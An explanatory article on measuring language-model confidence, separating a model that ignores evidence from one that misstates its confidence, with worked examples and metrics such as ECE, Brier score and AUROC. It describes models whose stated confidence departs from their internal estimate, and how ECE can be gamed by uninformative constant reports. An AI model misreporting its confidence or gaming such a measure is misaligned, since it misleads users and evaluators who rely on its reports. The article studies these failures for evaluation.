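# Ignoring evidence and misstating confidence: two distinct failures of AI models

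## What is the difference between ignoring evidence and stating the wrong confidence?

Language models often answer questions with incomplete information, such as whether a patient is ill or whether a document supports a claim. To handle that uncertainty well, a model must use the information in the input to judge how probable an answer is, then report a level of confidence that matches that probability. A model can fail at either step while doing the other correctly. Most research has focused on the second step. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) points out that calibration studies usually hold the evidence for each question fixed, so they cannot show whether the model's confidence would have changed if the evidence had been different.

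A model should base its belief on the evidence and its stated confidence on that belief. Evidence is anything in the model's input that bears on how likely a claim or answer is to be true, such as a laboratory result or a retrieved article. Belief is the probability the model gives to the claim after processing that input. Stated confidence is the certainty the model reports, as a number or in words like "probably". A model is insensitive to input when the evidence changes in a way that should change its belief, but the belief stays the same. It misstates its confidence when it reports a different probability from the one it arrived at.

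*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) takes its standard from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Confirming evidence should raise the probability of a claim, disconfirming evidence should lower it, and irrelevant material should leave it unchanged. So beliefs should respond to relevant changes in the input (responsiveness) and stay the same under irrelevant ones (invariance). Invariance can be hard to judge. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, a passage that belonged to a different science question, its average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%. This is not a clear violation of invariance, because the model's accuracy also fell by 14 points, which gave it some reason to be less sure of its answers.

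### A test result and two models

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. That makes 90 true positives and 90 false positives, so a patient with a positive result has a 50% chance of being ill, up from 10% before the test. Of the 820 patients with a negative result, 10 are ill, which is about 1.2%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers with less counting if one works in odds. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, derives this form by writing the rule once for each of two rival hypotheses and dividing one equation by the other. The overall probability of the evidence cancels, which leaves

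posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive result it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The prior odds of illness are 100 to 900, or 1/9, so the posterior odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. For a negative result the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 and the posterior odds are 1/81, which is 1 patient in 82, or about 1.2%. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it should not change the probability of the claim.

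Suppose two models read the patients' files. The constant model reports a 10% chance of illness for every patient, whatever the test result. That figure matches the frequency of illness across all 1,000 patients, but the model treats every result as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1. Its report matches its belief, so its only fault is that the evidence doesn't change that belief. The overstating model correctly updates its belief to 50% after a positive result but reports 90%, so its fault is in the report.

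A doctor who knew how much the overstating model overstates could read its 90% as 50%. No such correction works for the constant model, because it gives the same probability to the 180 patients with positive results and the 820 with negative ones.

### Two things "miscalibrated" can mean

A model is calibrated, in the usual sense, if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence should be true. The overstating model is miscalibrated because only half of the patients it rates at 90% are ill. It also has a separate defect, since it reports 90% when its own estimate is 50%. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

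A model's report of its confidence can easily be faithful but not calibrated, or the reverse. If the model mistakenly arrives at 90% for the patients with positive results and reports 90%, the report is faithful but badly calibrated. If it arrives at 90% but reports 50% because it learned from its training text to write that after such a test, the report is calibrated but unfaithful. Stephanie Lin and colleagues remarked that a calibrated model could still be dishonest in a way, since it could be imitating a calibrated person. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) cites the remark as a sign that researchers who speak of a model's confidence mean something inside the model, not just a useful number they can extract from it.

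*MetaFaith* (2025) scores faithfulness by splitting a response into assertions. Each assertion gets a decisiveness between 0 and 1, for how firmly the wording commits to it, and an intrinsic confidence between 0 and 1, for how sure the model is on some internal measure. With N assertions the score is

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

so that 1 is a perfect match. The paper's example is a response that calls Obama an American politician and adds that he was "possibly born in 1961". If a model were fully sure of the first part and stated it flatly, and were 80% sure of the second but worded it at 50%, the score would be 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85. Obama was in fact born in 1961, and that makes no difference to the result. The overstating model would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on its patients with positive results.

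In real models, the gap between the two standards can be very large. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied seven models, most of which write out long reasoning before they answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 6% of its answers right. The wording of its reasoning steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68, and its average internal confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73 on three different measures. On average, the wording was about as confident as the model's internals, but both were far above its accuracy. The comparison is loose, because the confidence figures are for reasoning steps and the accuracy is for final answers. Matching averages can also hide mismatches within single responses.

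### What a model's belief could be

All this assumes that the model has a belief to compare its report with, and it is unclear what counts as a belief in a language model. A modest working definition is the probability the model gives to a claim, however we measure it.

Keeling and Street illustrate the common methods for measuring a model's confidence with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and accept its answer, such as 75%. The researcher can also ask 100 times who directed the film and count the answers; 95 answers of "David Fincher" suggest a belief of about 95%. A third method is to ask whether the claim is true or false and look up the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next token (a token is a word or word fragment).

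Taking the reply at face value cannot reveal misstated confidence, because it treats belief and report as the same thing. The problem with counting answers is that the counts depend on temperature, a user setting that controls how random the output is. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. A model that puts "yes" at 75% and "no" at 25% when T is 1 will put "yes" at 90% when T is 0.5 and at about 63% when T is 2. Presumably, changing the temperature does not change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest fixing T at 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full distribution, though they add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should track a belief.

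Token probabilities avoid the sampling, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a more basic worry, that they describe which token is likely to come next, not how strongly the model holds a proposition. Someone has to supply a rule for inferring confidence from token probabilities. A true-or-false question is one such rule, but it also changes the text that the model is continuing.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to predict whether a claim is true or an answer is right. The model's internal estimate is the probability of being right that the probe recovers. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes using several probes on several related claims. If their outputs together come close to a proper probability distribution, one might say the model has a belief, possibly an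 uncertain one. If the outputs conflict, the model may have no belief, or the probes may have missed it.

How much a model appears to understate its confidence can depend on how that confidence is measured. Gani and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, on the same expert exam and got an average confidence of 0.82 from a method that draws on hidden states, 0.70 from resampling and 0.61 from token probabilities. The average decisiveness of the model's wording was about 0.55, so it understated its confidence badly by the hidden-state measure but only a little by token probabilities.

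A different approach treats a model's belief as whatever best explains its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and then tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict the responses. For the most capable models it could, and one stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the hidden number's predictive performance.

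This is probably the best reason to treat a strong model's report as a usable measure of its belief, but it does not settle whether the scale is right. The method uses the stated probability to set the scale of the hidden number, so if a model reported 90% but acted on 50%, the mismatch would show only in its decisions. For instance, it might refuse bets that would be favourable at 90%. Smolin and Wilder also looked for this mismatch. Of the three models whose decisions they plot, the strongest came closest to acting at the thresholds in its instructions. The thresholds at which weaker models acted shifted with the wording of the prompt, and were often higher when it presented the decision as a bet.

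Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, meaning one fixed set of weights, from an instance, meaning those weights together with a particular text in the context window. When they had two models reason several times about the same case, roughly half of the variation in the reported probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the instances wrote. Evidence in an input reaches an instance, so a test of responsiveness has to measure whether the instance's belief changes. The instance's own reasoning can also change that belief.

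*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the beliefs researchers collect from models in separate conversations often break the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of all the possible answers may not add up to 100%. Stronger models mostly follow the rules within one conversation. A report of inconsistent beliefs can still be faithful because, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes, a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent with one another.

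### Other uses of the word "sensitivity"

In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, which is 90% in the example. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity from what a patient wants to know, the chance of being ill given a positive result, which is 50% here. Confusing the two is called the inverse fallacy, and doctors have been found to commit it. A model that committed it would report 90%, as the overstating model does, but it would also believe 90%, so its report would be faithful.

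Psychologists who study confidence use "sensitivity" for how well a person's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, though "discrimination" is a less confusing word for this. Li and colleagues require "evidence sensitivity" of a model, which is close to responsiveness but stricter. When new evidence changes the model's chance of answering correctly, its confidence has to change by the same amount. If adding a scan to a patient's file raised a model's success rate from 40% to 70%, its confidence should rise by 30 points. A rise of 5 points would count as a failure, even though the model had responded to the scan.

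### The same distinction in psychology

Psychologists have found this problem in people too. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that their subjects usually revised probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, online edition 2013), estimated that people need two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as they should after one. He thought the fault lay mainly between evidence and belief, because people understood each item of evidence well enough but failed to combine the items properly.

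Du Charme suspected instead that the error was in how people reported their confidence. He showed 26 students at the University of Michigan a series of heights, all from men or all from women, and asked for the odds that the group was men or women. Their answers were nearly optimal when the correct odds were within 10 to 1 either way, and too cautious beyond that. They were too cautious even after a single height if it was strong enough evidence, which a failure to combine items cannot explain. Du Charme concluded that the students processed the evidence properly within the 10 to 1 range but had trouble giving extreme responses. However, when he started them at odds of 100 to 1, they revised well up to nearly 1,000 to 1, so large numbers alone cannot explain their caution.

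Other experiments had found people overconfident, which seems to contradict conservatism. Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, online edition 2012), traced both patterns to a habit of focusing on the strength of evidence and making too little of its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how much of it there is or how far one can trust it. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes an early version of the work, in which 16 Stanford students judged a coin that favoured one side by 3 to 2, without knowing which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both have three more heads than tails, so Bayes' rule gives a 77% probability that the coin favours heads in either case. The students' median answers were 85% for three spins and 59.5% for seventeen, because they relied on the proportion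 of heads and made too little of the number of spins. On Griffin and Tversky's account, the students made the error when they weighed the evidence, though someone who saw only the 85% might take it for a sound belief stated with too much confidence.

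## How is miscalibration measured?

Researchers measure calibration across many answers. A single answer is not enough, because even a calibrated model is wrong about 30% of the time when it is 70% sure. Some measures compare the model's confidence with how often it is right, others test only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and a few combine the two.

### Expected calibration error

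The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula as

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses three levels of confidence:

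| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points too confident | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points too confident | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points not confident enough | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Overconfidence accounts for 0.09 of this and underconfidence for 0.04. If all 100 answers were in one bin, the average confidence would be 81% and the accuracy 76%, so the ECE would be only 0.05, because the underconfidence would offset part of the overconfidence.

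ECE does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Across its question sets, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points. This measure cannot replace ECE, because a model that is far too confident on half its answers and not nearly confident enough on the rest could score zero.

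A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points for 95% and 75% confidence lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the point for 55% lies above it. Unlike the ECE of 0.13, the diagram also shows that the model's accuracy hardly rises with its confidence, from 75% in the least confident bin to 80% in the most confident.

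### The choice of bins

Researchers divide confidence into bins differently. Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals plus an extra bin for answers at exactly 100%, while *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates on noisy data, used 15 intervals. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin, but narrow bins hold so few answers that chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers 75% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 75% by about 8 points on average. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these gaps don't cancel out across bins, and even a perfectly calibrated model usually gets an ECE above zero.

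Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, propose an estimator that doesn't use bins. They split the data into parts and train a small model on all but one of them to predict, from the confidence value alone, how likely an answer is to be right. On the remaining part, they use this prediction only to judge whether each confidence value was too high or too low. If they judge it too high, they count the confidence minus the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and if too low, the outcome minus the confidence. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the results.

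For the 20 answers at 55% in the example, the small model should predict that the confidence is too low. The 15 right answers then contribute 0.45 each and the 5 wrong ones −0.55 each, for a total of 4, or 0.20 per answer, which is the gap in the table. If the small model instead predicted that the confidence was too high, these answers would lower the estimate. The estimate therefore tends to be lower than the true error, whereas binned ECE tends to be higher.

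Berta and colleagues tested this on classifiers for tabular data, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. For yes-or-no predictions, V-ECE and its variants overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials, while most estimators fitted to the same data they scored did so in 69% to 98%. But V-ECE was no more accurate overall than ordinary ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin, and had a clear advantage only for predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

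The choice of ECE estimator may not matter much for language models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the calibration of two kinds of confidence on 20 combinations of models and datasets. Switching to another estimator shifted the difference between the two by less than 0.03 on average, while changing the prompt used to measure one of them shifted it by 0.29.

### Proper scoring rules

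The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

At 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one. The average over the 100 answers in the example is 0.20. Interpreting that average requires knowing how often the model was right. As *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* notes, an uninformative model scores 0.25 when the two outcomes are equally common, and this figure changes with their frequency. At an accuracy of 76%, a model that reported 76% every time would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. The model in the example does worse, so its varying confidence was less useful than a constant.

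Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. A wrong answer has a loss of 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinity at 100%. The Brier score for a single answer is never more than 1, so log loss penalizes false certainty much more heavily.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, put it as the requirement that a measure "cannot be fooled". For the Brier score the proof is short. If a model believes p and reports r, it expects a score of

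p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the model minimizes its expected score by setting r equal to p. If p is 70%, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a report of 70% and 0.25 for a report of 90%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the stated confidence of 15 leading models, uses the Brier score because it rewards honest reports.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can sometimes get a better expected score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model answers two questions and correctly believes that its chances of being right are 40% and 60%. If it reports those numbers, each answer gets its own bin, and the expected ECE is 0.48. If it reports 50% for both, they share a bin where the errors can cancel, and the expected ECE falls to 0.24. The expected Brier score, where lower is also better, is 0.24 for the honest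 report and 0.25 for the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be high for an honest forecaster even with a lot of data. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers a version of ECE that treats every distinct reported probability as its own bin. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster hardly ever repeats a number, so its ECE stays above 1/3 however many forecasts it makes. A forecaster that always reports 50% gets an ECE close to zero. Developers who select or train models on ECE therefore have a reason to prefer uninformative confidence.

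The Brier score does not solve this on its own, because it mixes calibration with how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. The term p(1 − p) remains even when every reported probability is correct. Hartline and colleagues therefore designed a calibration measure that is also proper. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible boundaries.

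*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly proper and still meet the basic requirements of a calibration measure when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a proper measure for yes-or-no forecasts stops being proper when applied directly to a model's confidence in its chosen answer, though a corrected version is proper.

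### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

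The 76 right and 24 wrong answers in the example make 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 665 pairs and ties in 664. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (665 + 332) / 1,824, or about 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. If the model halved all its confidence values, the AUROC would still be 0.55, but the ECE would rise from 0.13 to about 0.36. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even women at very high risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery.

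Poor calibration can have large practical effects even when discrimination is good. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of heart disease risk tested on 2 million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206.

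Some uncertainty scores for language models are not probabilities. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) rescales its scores so that the least uncertain answer in a dataset gets a confidence of 1 and the most uncertain gets 0, then computes ECE. The rescaling does not affect AUROC, but it makes ECE depend on the two most extreme answers in the dataset, so AUROC is the safer measure for such scores.

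### The calibration slope

Another approach, which goes back to the statistician David Cox, describes miscalibration with two numbers, an intercept α and a slope β. Researchers fit them by logistic regression:

ln(actual odds of being right) = α + β × ln(stated odds)

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept measures whether confidence is too high or too low overall, and researchers often estimate it separately with the slope held at 1. The slope measures whether confidence values are too spread out. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, the actual odds are the square root of the stated odds, so claims made with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) are true 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and claims made with 10% confidence are true 25% of the time.

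A slope below one therefore means that the model's probabilities are too extreme in both directions. In the example with 100 answers, the slope is about 0.16, because a large rise in confidence comes with almost no rise in accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article describes a model of coronary artery disease developed at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its estimates were too high overall and too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a model can have a nearly perfect intercept and slope while its reliability diagram departs from the diagonal, because a straight-line fit can miss a curve.

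Published slopes and intercepts are not always comparable. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* fits its slope by ordinary linear regression on the confidence itself, not on the log odds. Its measure of overall bias is positive when a model is overconfident, whereas the intercept used in medicine is negative in that case.

### How researchers obtain the confidence

All these measures need a confidence value, and the result can depend heavily on whether that value comes from token probabilities, a number the model states or agreement between samples.

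When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, so longer answers get lower values. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which gives 90% here. This corrects for length, but the result may not match the chance that the answer is right.

Kim and Kang showed how much token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. They kept the answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the grades of those answers, fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average ECE was almost the same in both cases, at 0.309 and 0.308, even though the probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question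 and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

The prompt also changed how well token probabilities ranked the answers. Their average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the models' stated confidence, so either method could look better depending on the prompt. The original prompt is probably the fairer choice for a model judging its own answers, because the model would use the score under that prompt.

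Measuring stated confidence requires only the model's text output, so it works for commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities. However, it does not distinguish between two problems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when the stated confidence is inaccurate, the model may not register its own uncertainty, or it may register the uncertainty but express it badly.

A model's confidence score can also depend more on an answer's wording than on its truth. Kim and Kang had models rate their confidence in ready-made answers. The models gave right answers only about 6 points more than plausible wrong ones. On a trivia dataset, they gave the standard form of a right answer 11 points more than another accepted form of the same answer.

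Measuring agreement between samples also works without access to the model's internals, but it takes several times as much computation, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with two other methods on 50 hard science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave the token "True" when judging its own answer. However, stated confidence was best for deciding which answers to keep, and 50 questions were too few to show which method is best overall.

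Combining methods may help. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had models judge factual claims. They combined the gap between the token probabilities of "true" and "false" with a check on the model's explanations, one assuming the claim was true and one assuming it was false. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, this gave an ECE of 12.9 points, compared with 23.5 for stated confidence. Part of that improvement could come simply from lower scores. A model that puts 75% on "true" and 25% on "false" gets a certainty of only 0.5, and lowering an overconfident model's scores reduces its ECE even if the ranking gets no better.

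### When the model is always 99% sure

Confidence is saturated when a model gives nearly every answer the same very high value. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found an extreme case in Apple's language model of about 3 billion parameters, which app developers can run on users' devices. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, its ECE was 70.1 points and its AUROC was 0.47.

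When a model's stated confidence is always about 99%, the ECE reflects little more than its accuracy. The ECE is then about 99 minus the percentage of correct answers, so an ECE of 70 means the model was right about 29% of the time. If the questions were easy enough for it to get 95% right, the same habit would give an ECE of about 4, and the model would seem well calibrated without being any better at recognising its mistakes. Pandey and colleagues call the large ECE "partly mechanical" for this reason and put more weight on the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.47, which means that the small variations in stated confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

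Users could not tell which confident answers were wrong from the rest of the output either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to spot these errors from 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. It reached an AUROC of only 0.55.

Agreement among five sampled answers predicted the model's errors better than its stated confidence did. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence. This suggests that much of the problem was in how the model reported its confidence, since its answers varied more when it was likely to be wrong but its stated confidence hardly changed. In a test on 103 factual questions, withholding answers when the samples disagreed raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 43% to 83%, but the model then answered only 28% of the questions.

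### The need for right answers

To compute any of these measures, a researcher has to know whether each answer was right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration differs from its other examples because this information has to come from outside the model.

How researchers grade answers can also change the result. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting close variants, accuracy fell by about 11 points, and the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities read after the bare question changed by 0.18.

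In a few cases, researchers know the true probability, so they do not need individual outcomes. Michael and colleagues told models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked them to guess the age of death and give the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the correct chance from US life tables.

Most standard benchmarks include correct answers, so developers could report calibration with little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended tasks, because many different responses to a request for advice or a summary can be acceptable, and researchers have not agreed on how to mark one right or wrong.

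## Can a calibrated model ignore its evidence?

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore the evidence in its input. In the patient example, the constant model does this by reporting a 10% chance of illness for everyone. Suppose the overstating model reports 90% after a positive test and 1% after a negative one. The table compares both with a model that reports the correct figures, 50% and 1.2%. Here ECE and AUROC apply to the reported chance of illness, with ill patients in place of right answers.

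| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Overstating | 0.074 | 0.90 | 0.084 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.90 | 0.055 |

The constant model has a perfect ECE because exactly 10% of the patients it rates at 10% are ill. Nearly all of the overstating model's ECE comes from the 180 patients with positive results, whom it rates 40 points too high (0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072). But the overstating model ranks patients well. Of the 90,000 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient gets the higher figure in 72,900 and the two tie in 16,200, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. It also has a slightly better Brier score than the constant model. A developer who compared the two models on ECE alone would choose the constant model, which ignores the test result.

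*CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warn that a model can get a low ECE by reporting its average accuracy for every answer. Something close to this happens in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two ways of training a model's confidence and found similarly low ECE for both in most cases. But when there were few labelled answers to learn from, the simpler method had a worse AUROC, probably because it had learned little more than the average accuracy.

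### Where each failure appears in the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into parts that separate the two failures. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits the first step of this split to Sanders in 1963 and the second to Murphy in 1973.

Take all the patients to whom a model gives the same probability p, and let f be the share of them who are ill. For a patient with outcome y (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), the error p − y equals (p − f) + (f − y). Squaring this and averaging over the group makes the cross term vanish, because f is the average of y. That leaves

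average of (p − y)² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the squared gap between the report and the frequency. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which relabelling the group cannot reduce.

Murphy's step brings in the overall frequency of illness, F, which is 10% here. The variance of the outcomes across all patients, F(1 − F), is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. So the average of f(1 − f) is F(1 − F) minus the average of (f − F)², and

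Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where calibration error is the average of (p − f)², resolution is the average of (f − F)², and uncertainty is F(1 − F). Uncertainty depends only on the patients. Resolution is high when a model sorts patients into groups whose frequencies of illness are far from the overall one.

| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
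|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Overstating | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.055 |

The constant model puts everyone in one group, so it has no resolution. The overstating model sorts patients into the same groups as the correct model, so its score is worse only because of calibration error. Relabelling its 90% as 50% and its 1% as 1.2% would lower its score from 0.084 to 0.055. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that both terms can be calculated from such a relabelling. Calibration error is the improvement from relabelling (0.084 − 0.055), and resolution is the relabelled model's advantage over always reporting the overall frequency (0.090 − 0.055). Zhu and Ebert, in their work on verifying weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

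The overstating model's lead over the constant model depends on how much it overstates. If it reported 95% after a positive test, its Brier score would be 0.091, slightly worse than the constant model's. One therefore has to look at the terms of the score, not just the total, to tell which failure a model has.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper scoring rule splits in a similar way, and that a better-informed forecaster gets better resolution. But low resolution doesn't prove that a model ignored its evidence, because the evidence may have been worthless. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the correct model would also report 10% for everyone.

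*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applied Murphy's split to 12 language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash. After each task, the models rated their confidence and six other things, such as effort and pleasantness, from 1 to 10. Averaged across models, confidence had reasonable resolution but a high calibration error, which is the overstating model's pattern. Pleasantness ratings had a lower calibration error than some of the more useful ratings, but only because they stayed close to the mean.

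### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0 and 0.25. A forecaster who said 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one would be miscalibrated, but would have a Brier score of 0.0625 and be far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

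The second forecaster in this example at least knows the right average. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing even that, whatever the weather. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could be calibrated by announcing each day's true probability of rain, so there is a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games, then implies that a single randomized way of forecasting works against every strategy the rainmaker could use. Hart's version guarantees a calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days, or at most 0.1 after 1,000 days.

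The forecaster has to randomize, and Foster and Hart cite earlier work on this point by the statistician Philip Dawid and others. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, a rainmaker who knew the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, though they still consider calibration useful. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) likewise notes that calibration cannot distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures. The Foster–Vohra result means that a good calibration record alone is very weak evidence that a forecaster has looked at anything relevant. It doesn't describe how language models become calibrated, because the Foster–Vohra forecaster sees the outcome after every forecast and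 a deployed model usually doesn't.

### Errors between problems and within them

High resolution does not show that a model uses its evidence either, because a model that recognizes which questions are easy can have high resolution even if it ignores the documents supplied with them. To separate recognizing easy questions from using evidence, Li and colleagues pose the same problem several times with different parts of the evidence, and call each version an evidence state. In each state, c is the model's confidence before it answers and p is its actual chance of answering correctly.

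Their Proposition 1 divides the mean squared error of the confidence into two parts:

average of (c − p)² = error between problems + error within problems

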